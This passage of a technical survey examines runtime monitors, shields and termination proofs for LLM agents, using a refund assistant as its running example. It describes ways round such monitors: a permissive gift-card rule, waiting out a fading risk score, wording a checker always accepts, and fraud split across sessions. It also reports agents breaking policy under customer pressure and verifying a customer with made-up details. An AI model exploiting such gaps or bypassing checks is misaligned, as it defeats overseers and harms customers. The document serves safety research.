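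The language also has rules of the form "after calling $A$, the agent must call $B$", such as sending a receipt after a refund. Agent-C allows the refund because the model could still send a receipt afterward. Although Agent-C can block an early refund, it can't make the model send the receipt. If the model ends the session without sending one, Agent-C marks the session as ending in error. The theorem guarantees that every session that ends normally satisfies all the rules, but it doesn't cover sessions that end in error.

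Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, running each task three times. Another language model played the customer. The completion figures in the table are safe success rates, which count a task only if the agent completed it and obeyed the rules.

| Model and domain | Runs that obeyed all rules, without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
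|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every run obeyed all the rules. The agents also completed more tasks safely, probably because the model can try again after a rejection. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The monitor raised Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

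The 100% figure applies only to the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and doesn't check whose card it is. A run could therefore satisfy the rule and still break the policy, though the refund tool may check ownership separately. The guarantee also assumes that database queries return correct answers and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. A shop with many sessions open at once would have to prevent such changes itself.

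### Intervening before a bad state is close

Refusing a refund at the last moment works because the refund hasn't been issued yet, but other bad states may be impossible to prevent that late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is far from the kitchen after nine and a half minutes, blocking its next action won't get it back in time.

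ProbGuard estimates the risk earlier, using past runs. An expert first chooses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers together form a simplified state. The software then counts how often past runs moved from each state $i$ to each state $j$, and estimates the probability of that move as

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\alpha}$$

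Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. In the kitchen example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 moves from its starting state, or about 17%.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. While the agent runs, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the chance of never reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. Suppose a refund assistant without a wrapper issued an unverified refund in 10% of sessions in which the customer argued about the identity check, and in 0.1% of other sessions. A monitor with a threshold of 95% would intervene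 as soon as a customer began to argue, perhaps by handing the case to staff.

In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% compared with no monitor. The agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it originally did, so an agent that used to finish half its tasks would now finish about 40%. Stopping the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it completed fewer tasks than when prompted to reconsider. In simulated driving, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that gave no false alarms.

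Wang and colleagues also offer a *probably approximately correct* guarantee: with enough past runs, the estimated probabilities are close to the true ones with high confidence. This holds only if past and future runs come from the same process and the simplified state includes everything that affects the risk. If a customer's third attempt at persuasion is more dangerous than the first, but the state records only that the customer has argued, the monitor will underestimate the risk at the third attempt. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of the chain, not whether the intervention works.

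Rare failures are a particular problem. Suppose that 3,000 past moves from some state never led to an unverified refund, and that four next states are possible. The estimated chance of an unverified refund on the next move is about 0.03% with $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.003% with $\alpha = 0.1$. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of $\alpha$, since the data are the same.

### Whether a blocked agent still finishes its task

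When a monitor blocks an action, the agent must find another way to complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents do this on the same 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject its own proposals. In the third, the verifier's prompt also included the company's policy rules. They ran every combination of task, model and design three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

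The model could revise a rejected proposal, making up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the software carried out the last one anyway. A script then checked the logs for state-changing actions before authentication, irreversible actions without the customer's confirmation, and identifiers that the model had made up.

| Model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier with policy |
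|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the verifier that had no policy rules. The verifier didn't cause these low rates, since safe success was no higher without it, but it did make the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rates to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. A simpler explanation, suggested by the table, is that these models rarely complete a task without a violation, whether or not anything blocks them.

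Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on retail tasks. This figure can't cover every violation the script counted. The script found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes, or at least 280 episodes in each design. If the verifier had caught 94.1% of these violations, it would have rejected over 4,000 proposals in that setting alone, but the whole study recorded only about 2,500 rejections. The verifier was probably good at catching a narrower set of violations.

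Allowing more turns didn't solve the problem. GLM-4-9B's overall success on airline tasks without a verifier rose from 14.7% after 10 turns to 28.7% after 30, but GPT-OSS-20B stopped improving after 10 to 15 turns. In a separate retail test with limits of up to 80 turns, GPT-OSS-20B's overall success rose by two percentage points between 15 and 30 turns and then stayed the same, while its safe success remained near zero. The rule that let a third rejected proposal through also had little effect. It applied in only 28 episodes, and counting those as failures would have removed one success.

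Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study and needs independent replication. Sah and colleagues add that much larger models may recover better from a rejection. Agent-C's results already suggest that the problem isn't general. On the same retail tasks, Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B, reached 42% safe success with Agent-C. The two studies differed in what they counted as violations as well as in their verifiers, so the gap between 42% and almost zero doesn't measure how much better a solver enforces rules than a language model does.

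#### Where the details came from

In one retail episode, a customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. This session would pass a rule that requires a successful identity check before a refund, even though the customer never proved who they were. The refund wrapper has the same weakness if the model fills in the details for the identity service.

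Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. A shop's gate would also have to accept details the customer typed, since the first lookup has no earlier results to draw on. The gate can apply this rule only if the trace records where each detail came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds, from a study of existing security benchmarks, that the value of a formal monitor depends as much on what the trace records as on which rules its language can express.

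#### Good judgments about single actions

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. They took 40 ordinary tasks that their agent could already do and made 45 versions with a hazard, such as an unrelated file that a careless shortcut would overwrite. Every version could still be completed safely. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely (62.2%) and the other 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the best guardrail, unsafe completions fell to 15 (33.3%) and safe completions stayed at 28.

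So the guardrail stopped a net two unsafe completions and turned neither into a safe one. A difference that small could also be due to chance. The same guardrail had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 separate actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, but it did much worse on actions from the tasks with hazards. It judged each action from the instruction and the current screen. Saving a file, for example, looks normal unless the guardrail also considers what the file contains and who else needs it.

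Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a much better result for a system in which a language model proposes actions and a separate program checks them against formal rules. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, it completed 80.1% of tasks with no violations, while guardrails that generated code completed 15.4%. Having language models check their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or got the arithmetic wrong. The constraints included medication limits and spending thresholds, which a program can check exactly. As with Agent-C, "no violations" means no action broke the formal rules.

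### Steering an agent towards completion

None of these monitors chooses an action that would complete the task. A *shield* can do this by overriding an agent's choices. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that enforce liveness as well as safety. The method requires a finite map of the states and the moves possible from each one. It uses this map to calculate which moves the agent must never make and which it must keep making to progress.

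The agent assigns a probability to each possible move. The shield removes unsafe moves and raises the probability of useful ones by an amount that an operator can adjust while the agent runs. This interferes less than forcing a particular move, and can still ensure that the agent eventually makes a useful one. If a useful move keeps becoming available and has at least a 5% chance each time, the agent will eventually make it with probability one, after at most 20 opportunities on average. In the demonstration, a robot on a grid collects rewards while the shield makes it keep returning to certain squares. A stronger setting makes it return more often, but usually reduces the rewards it collects.

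The method covers all *ω-regular* properties, which include most of the temporal-logic properties people write, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It requires information about which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. The guarantee applies in states from which some strategy can meet the goal, either always or with probability one. Anand, Nayak and colleagues also prove that the agent's expected reward can stay as close as desired to the best possible if the agent can get from any of these states to any other.

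A refund session has no such map. The wrapper's three variables are enough to block an unverified refund, but we can't tell from them which message would persuade a customer to find an old order number. Even if we could, the customer might never reply, and then no strategy could guarantee that the session closes correctly. The shield also needs the probability of each of the agent's moves, which the provider of a rented model may not supply.

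A simplified map could help, but safety and progress need different simplifications. The map may include impossible moves without making the agent less safe, because a shield that guards against too much is still safe. But to ensure progress, every useful move on the map must really be available, or the shield may keep steering the agent towards a step it can't take. Anand, Nayak and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding maps that meet both requirements and let the shield interfere as little as possible. A shop could draw a reliable map for part of the job, such as the steps after it has approved a refund. The shield could then make sure that the assistant requests the payment, sends the receipt and closes the case.

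### Risk that builds up across sessions

A monitor that resets after each session can miss a problem that develops over several. Suppose refunds above €200 need staff approval, and a customer makes a false €60 claim in each of five sessions. Each claim looks like an ordinary small refund, but the customer collects €300 without approval.

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in agents that repeatedly find new work, do it and save notes for the next round. Most safeguards for such agents reset after each task. If failures are independent, a safeguard that works on 95% of tasks is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 tasks.

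Their main result doesn't need independence. If everything a monitor can read has the same probability distribution during an attack as during honest work, the monitor will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however capable it is. A better model for judging single €60 refunds wouldn't help the shop, but a running total for each customer would.

One possible remedy is a risk score that carries over between rounds and gradually fades. If $r_i$ is the risk found in round $i$, the score is

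$$\Xi_i = \max(r_i,\; \gamma\,\Xi_{i-1})$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An attacker can simply wait for it to fade. If the score is 0.9, the system blocks anything above 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.8, then three quiet rounds are enough. The wait is just as short if the agent is going to run for years. LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, sets $\gamma$ to 1 permanently once the agent has clearly broken a fixed rule, such as one about who may authorize an action. A high score by itself doesn't have this effect, because legitimate work can look risky too.

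LoopHarness also limits the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\le\; B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta}$$

This limit doesn't depend on how many rounds the agent runs. $B$ is a budget for violations that fixed rules can detect. Up to $m$ irreversible actions can happen between checks, so the agent may exceed the budget by up to $m-1$ before it stops. A language model has to recognize other violations, and $\delta$ is the lowest chance that it does so in any round. Detection then takes at most $1/\delta$ rounds on average, with up to $m$ actions in each.

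If $B$ is 3, $m$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.25, the limit is 12 actions. If $\delta$ is 0.01 instead, the limit is 204. Without a positive minimum for $\delta$, there is no limit. An attacker who finds wording that the checking model always accepts would remove that minimum, although the part of the limit from fixed rules would still hold.

In tests of attacks that span several rounds, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with between 88.4% and 97.6% against the other defences. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the target tasks when there was no attack. Wu and colleagues designed these attacks to exploit the information that other defences discard, so the comparison provides little evidence about how those defences handle attacks within a single task.

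The limit stays constant because LoopHarness eventually stops the agent. In a shop, one customer's fraud could therefore halt refunds for everyone, so keeping a separate score for each customer would make sense. If the score never fades, a person also needs to be able to clear it. Otherwise, an honest customer whose account a thief once used might never get another refund from the assistant.

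## Proving that a task is eventually finished

A refund session always ends, because the wrapper cuts it off after 50 tool calls or ten minutes. The case may still be open at that point, so proving that the session ends does not prove that the assistant closes the case correctly.

### Stopping and succeeding

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a loop in which one language model drafts an answer, another criticizes the draft, and the first revises it. The loop can stop early if the critic approves, the drafts have almost stopped changing in meaning, or their measured quality has stopped rising. Otherwise it stops after a fixed number of rounds, $T_{\max}$. Shrivastava proves that the loop always stops within $T_{\max}$ rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts, because a counter rises by one in every round and the software stops the loop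 when the counter reaches $T_{\max}$, regardless of the other rules.

The proof doesn't depend on the answer, so the theorem holds even if every draft is wrong. In the experiments, more rounds didn't improve the answers. On 60 test questions, the answers after six rounds had an average quality score of 0.670 out of 1, while the first drafts scored 0.700 and used 86% fewer tokens. The difference in quality could be due to chance ($p = 0.17$). Choosing the best round for each question in hindsight would have given 0.785, so the loop often produced a better answer than its final one. A small language model graded the answers, and many questions needed only one draft, so extra rounds may be more useful on longer tasks.

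An earlier version of the project claimed that repeated revision would bring the drafts ever closer to a single final answer. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions behave that way. In measurements, the change from one draft to the next shrank on average, but it shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs. Even a proof that the drafts settle on one answer would not show that the answer is correct.

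In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) proves a similar theorem for a wide class of agents and checks the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Under this theorem, an agent capped at $n$ steps stops within $n$ steps, even if it never calls the tool that signals it has finished. The theorem assumes that every model call and tool call returns, which is false if the order database hangs.

Liu also distinguishes clean termination, in which the agent calls a tool to signal that it has finished, from forced truncation, in which it runs out of steps. If the developers forget to give the agent this tool, every run ends in truncation. The shop should log how each run ends, because a high rate of truncation is a sign that the assistant isn't finishing its work. But clean termination shows only that the agent called the tool, and it may have done so before the task was finished.

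### Loops without an effective cap

Some deployed agents don't even have a proof that they stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that checks an agent's source code, without running it, for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. IAL-Scan translates the code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to others, including connections that an agent framework makes implicitly, and searches for cycles. For each cycle that can repeat a costly action or keep adding to the stored data, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A language model then filters out likely false alarms.

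The last check matters because a limit can be in the wrong place. Suppose a refund assistant looks up an order at most ten times before it reports a failure, but another part of the software restarts the lookup after every failure. The assistant can then go on forever, even though each round stops after at most ten lookups.

Hou and colleagues ran the program on 6,549 publicly available Python projects. It reported 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, by reading the code. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In a project called LiteRAG, the software requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan. Another 16 cases were loops of tool calls without a limit. One of these is in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model's reply contains neither a tool call nor usable text, the software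 adds a message requesting a real output and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply contains one or the other. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up large bills or tie up the model so that other users can't reach it.

About 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but this is probably an underestimate. The program covers only eight frameworks, and Hou and colleagues found seven more loops when they reviewed the alerts from two simpler methods on a subset of 264 projects. They also left out loops that have no visible fault in the code but make no progress, such as an assistant that asks the same question in slightly different words. However, they confirmed the loops by inspection and didn't run them until they failed. A loop with no limit may still stop every time in practice because the model eventually gives a usable reply, but the certifier can't rely on that.

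The shop should put a cap on the outermost loop and a time-out on every call. These limits ensure that the session ends, but proving that the case closes takes more work.

### A measure that falls with every step

Suppose the shop has approved a refund and the assistant has three jobs left: request the payment, send the receipt and close the case. The payment service sometimes fails, and the assistant then repeats the request. Sending the receipt and closing the case always succeed.

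The standard way to prove that such a loop finishes is to find a *ranking function*. This is a function $V$ that gives every state a whole number, zero or more, and falls by at least one at every step until the task is finished:

$$V(s') \;\le\; V(s) - 1 \qquad \text{for every step from an unfinished state } s \text{ to a state } s'$$

Since $V$ can't fall below zero, the task must finish within $V(s_0)$ steps, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The values of $V$ have to be whole numbers because a quantity that goes from 1 to ½ to ¼ can keep falling forever without reaching zero.

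The number of jobs left, which starts at 3, doesn't work as $V$ because it stays at 3 when a payment request fails. The proof should fail here, since the loop never finishes if the payment service is permanently down. Suppose instead that at most four requests can fail, and let $V$ be the number of jobs left plus the number of failures still possible, which starts at 7. Every call either completes a job or uses up one possible failure, so $V$ decreases by one each time and the case closes within seven calls.

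Shrivastava's theorem also has a ranking function: $T_{\max} - t$, the number of rounds left, which falls at every step whatever the models do. But it reaches zero when the loop has stopped, while the ranking function for the refund reaches zero only when the case has closed. A certifier can tell what a termination proof establishes by checking which states count as finished.

### A measure that falls on average

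The payment service may not have a fixed limit on failures. Suppose instead that each request succeeds with a probability of at least 0.3, whatever has happened before. Any number of failures in a row is then possible, so no ranking function exists. It is enough, though, for the measure to fall on average. If $V$ is never negative and, at every unfinished state,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_0, \dots, s_t\right] \;\le\; V(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

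for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, then the task finishes with probability one, after at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*, and one that falls like this a ranking supermartingale. The reason it works is that each step uses up at least $\varepsilon$ of the initial supply on average, and the supply can't go below zero. If the task had a positive chance of never finishing, the average number of steps would be infinite.

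In the refund example, $V$ counts the payment job as $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, and the other two jobs as 1 each, so it starts at about 5.3. Each payment request has at least a 0.3 probability of finishing the payment job, so it lowers $V$ by at least 1 on average. The receipt and the closing each lower $V$ by exactly 1. The case therefore closes with probability one, after at most about 5.3 calls on average.

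Unlike a ranking function, this measure can rise. Suppose an assistant has to correct three errors in an order record, and each edit removes an error with probability 0.8 but introduces a new one with probability 0.2. The number of errors falls by 0.6 per edit on average, so the assistant needs about five edits. If each edit instead removes an error with probability 0.4 and introduces one with probability 0.6, the number of errors tends to grow, and the chance that the assistant ever corrects the record is only about 30%. If both probabilities are 0.5, the assistant finishes with probability one, but the average number of edits is infinite, so certain completion can be worth very little to a customer who is waiting.

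### Progress assumptions

The proofs for the refund all concern the same loop. They differ in their *progress assumption*, the assumption that something needed for completion keeps happening:

| Assumption about payment requests | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds | The case closes in 3 calls |
| At most four requests fail | The case closes within 7 calls |
| Each request succeeds with probability at least 0.3, whatever happened before | The case closes with probability one, after at most 5.3 calls on average |
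| If the assistant keeps asking, a request eventually succeeds | The case closes eventually, with no limit on when |
| None | Nothing about whether the case closes |

Computer scientists call the assumption that a request eventually succeeds a fairness assumption. It is the easiest assumption to believe, since most services recover sooner or later, but it is a poor one for a certificate. It is a liveness property, so nobody can refute it from a log. The company could blame every open case on a payment service that was about to recover. By contrast, a fifth failure in the log would refute "at most four requests fail". Fairness is also little help when a session is capped at 50 calls, because the service might not recover until what would have been the 51st.

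Someone also has to be responsible for each assumption. The wrapper can replace the assumption "every call returns" with a time-out that counts a hung call as a failure. A shield can sometimes ensure that the assistant keeps asking, but it can't make the payment service answer, and nobody at the shop can make a customer reply. A proof should not assume that the model eventually chooses the right action, because the certificate is supposed to establish that the assistant does its job.

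Retrying can conflict with safety. If a payment service pays a customer but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant sees a failure and may pay the customer twice. The proof of completion would still hold if "finished" meant only that the customer had received the money. The usual solution is to give every retry the same reference number as the original request, so the service can recognize the repeat and pay only once.

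### The 4/δ theorem

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) apply the probabilistic method to systems in which a language model writes software and a verifier checks it. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants and passing a final check by a solver. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability $\delta$. If it fails, the system retries the same stage.

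For any $\delta$ above zero, the theorem guarantees that the system passes all four stages with probability one. An event with probability $\delta$ per attempt takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so the mean total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\delta} = \frac{4}{\delta}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of attempts. At $\delta = 0.3$, this is 13.3. The number of stages left divided by $\delta$ is a ranking supermartingale for this system. A success lowers it by $1/\delta$, and a success has probability $\delta$, so it falls by exactly 1 per attempt on average.

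The mean is not a suitable time limit. A system with $\delta = 0.3$ that stopped after 13 attempts would cut off about 42% of its runs, and it takes 30 attempts for 99% of them to finish. The exact chance that a run needs more than $k$ attempts is the chance of at most three successes in $k$ attempts:

$$P(\tau > k) = (1-\delta)^k \sum_{j=0}^{3} \binom{k}{j} \left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^j$$

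The paper's simpler upper bound, $(1-\delta)^k$ times a constant, is wrong because the sum in the exact formula grows roughly with the cube of $k$, so no constant can replace it. At $\delta = 0.3$, the chance of needing more than 30 attempts is at most 0.03% under the paper's bound, but it is actually about 0.9%. Anyone who used the bound to set a time-out would see far more time-outs than they expected.

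#### What the 90,000 trials tested

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the theorem, with a 100% success rate and averages very close to $4/\delta$. These trials were simulations that did not involve a language model. For each of nine values of $\delta$, from 0.1 to 0.9, the program simulated 10,000 runs, each time drawing four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and adding them up. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second.

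The simulation therefore checks the arithmetic, but it can't test whether a language model passes each stage with a constant probability, because the program assumes this. The paper leaves tests with real models to future work and acknowledges that $\delta$ may drift during a long run. Its conclusion that the results support deployment in production is much stronger than the trials justify.

#### Average success and impossible tasks

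The paper takes its typical values of $\delta$, between 0.36 and 0.88, from published success rates. For example, a system called Baldur proved 47.9% of the theorems in a benchmark at the first attempt. If Baldur had a 47.9% chance on every theorem, retrying would eventually prove them all, but the rate would be the same if it could always prove 47.9% of the theorems and never the rest, in which case retrying would achieve nothing. Baldur is probably somewhere between these two cases, and its average success rate doesn't show where.

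As with the refund cases whose order record is missing, if 5% of tasks are impossible, no number of retries takes eventual success above 95%, whatever the average success per attempt. Compare two assistants that both succeed on 60% of first attempts:

| | Every task has a 60% chance per attempt | 5% of tasks are impossible, the rest have a 63.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finished after 1 attempt | 60% | 60% |
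| Finished after 10 attempts | 99.99% | 95.0% |
| Finished eventually | 100% | 95% |
| Mean attempts per task, with no cap | 1.7 | Infinite |

The theorem requires a positive minimum chance of success for every task, after every history of failures. A certifier would have to defend this assumption, which is hard to do from data because a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt looks the same as an impossible one.

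Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues propose monitoring the recent average success rate. If it drops below 0.3, the system could clear the model's context or make its outputs more random. This may well help an assistant that keeps repeating the same mistake, but it doesn't help a customer whose order record is missing. Because of such cases, the shop would do better to promise completion only when, for instance, the order record exists and the customer replies. This promise can be true, and people can check from the log which cases it covers.

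### What undecidability rules out

All of these methods have a limit, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. The question of whether a program stops on a given input is called the *halting problem*. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

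The same limit applies to finishing a task. For any program $M$, we can build a refund assistant that first runs $M$ and then closes the case correctly. This assistant closes the case if and only if $M$ stops. A checker that could determine whether any assistant eventually closes its cases would therefore solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem* generalizes this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem also covers safety. For example, an assistant that runs $M$ and then pays an unverified customer is safe forever if and only if $M$ never stops.

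With a fixed horizon, however, we can check by running the program. For example, if we run it for 50 steps on a given input, we can see whether it reaches a bad state and whether it closes a case within those 50 steps.

The theorems show that no single method can give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. They don't rule out a proof for a particular program, such as the refund loop above, or a checker that sometimes gives no answer. A shop can use such a checker safely by deploying only the software that the checker verifies. This rejects some good software, but developers can usually rewrite a loop so that the checker can verify it. Searching for faults in other people's code, as Hou and colleagues did, is harder, because its developers didn't write it to be easy to check.

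A result about everything an AI system could compute doesn't settle how it behaves in one restricted use. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will display undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. An ordinary laptop can run programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, but it can also run a three-line loop that anyone can verify. Similarly, a session in the refund wrapper still stops after 50 calls, whatever the model inside it can compute.

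#### Whether machines that halt solve the problem

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems to be provably aligned from the beginning, rather than test arbitrary systems afterwards. Developers can combine a finite set of parts and operations proved to be aligned into an unlimited number of larger aligned systems. They also propose that every system should be guaranteed to reach a final state in a finite number of steps.

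The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* describes a filter that prevents unacceptable outputs from any model that always halts. The filter waits for the model's output, then runs a judge, a program assumed to decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the output fails, the filter replaces it with a dummy output that the judge accepts. A single call to a language model with a length limit always halts. An agent that calls the model in a loop may not, so the preprint adds a step counter that forces the loop into a final state.

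This is a sound way to enforce safety, and the refund wrapper does much the same thing. But the filtered assistant may still never close a case. A step counter makes it stop, but the preprint gives no way to show that it succeeds before it stops.

Guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable only if the length of inputs is also bounded, though the preprint claims that halting is enough. Consider a program that reads a number $n$, runs some program $M$ for $n$ steps, and misbehaves if $M$ has stopped by then. It halts on every input because it runs $M$ for only $n$ steps. But it misbehaves on some input exactly when $M$ eventually stops, so no general method can determine whether such a program ever misbehaves.

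In the preprint's example, inputs have a fixed length of $L$ bits, so a checker can try all $2^L$ of them. This makes the question decidable in principle, but rarely in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest about $2^{80}$ as the limit for a practical check, and a customer message of 100 characters at eight bits each has $2^{800}$ possible values. An invariant avoids this enumeration, if someone can find one.

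So "resolve" in the published paper's title overstates the result. The preprint says more cautiously that making alignment decidable "is not a solution for the alignment problem". It also leaves others to supply the judge.

### When guaranteed success requires dangerous exploration

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that safety conflicts with a guarantee that an assistant will learn whatever its surroundings require and so eventually succeed anywhere. Such a guarantee would otherwise let a certifier do without progress assumptions.

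They study reinforcement learners, agents that choose an action, observe the result and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The value of a policy is the average reward it can expect in future, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability one}$$

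Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value still possible. The agent eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position. This is less demanding than it may seem, because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap also counts as optimal, since the best possible value there is low too.

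The argument starts by showing that such an agent must try everything over and over:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to follow some course of action, but after a certain number of tries it never follows it again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one except that one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it sees exactly the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
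4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up a perfect future, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every environment.

The agent must therefore follow every such course of action infinitely often, and some of them may be dangerous. If a course of action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

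The theorem holds for any event, not only the agent's destruction. With probability one, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with some fixed minimum probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction. A capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself, and losing that ability would suggest that it had lost many others.

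For refunds, the event could be a payment to a customer who has failed the identity check. An assistant with this guarantee would eventually try every available way of making that payment, because it can't rule out that the next try would lead to perfect rewards forever. If the wrapper blocks all of these payments, the event is inaccessible and the theorem doesn't imply any harm, but the wrapper can't block irreversible harms that nobody has thought of.

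#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The guarantee must cover every computable environment, including very strange ones. The second environment in the argument is absurd, and an agent that could rule it out in advance wouldn't need to test it. Many theorems about reinforcement learning instead assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. That assumption avoids the problem in theory, but it doesn't fit mistakes such as sending money to a thief, which usually can't be reversed.

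The theorem also assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that already had them would have no reason to explore. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. They add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time would end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

The theorem also requires that the agent run forever and that the harm remain accessible, with opportunities that keep recurring and a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. It gives no time by which the harm must occur, so it is compatible with a certificate of bounded-time safety for 1,000 sessions. But without a time limit, an agent cannot keep both a promise to do as well as possible in every environment and a promise never to cause a harm that remains accessible.

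A weaker definition of optimality doesn't help much. If the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value only has to vanish on average over time, the agent can ignore opportunities that become very rare, but it must still try everything that keeps coming up regularly.

#### Giving up the universal guarantee

An agent can avoid this by exploring less. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by how likely it is, may decide that another experiment isn't worth the risk. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring before it finds the best policy. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their result.

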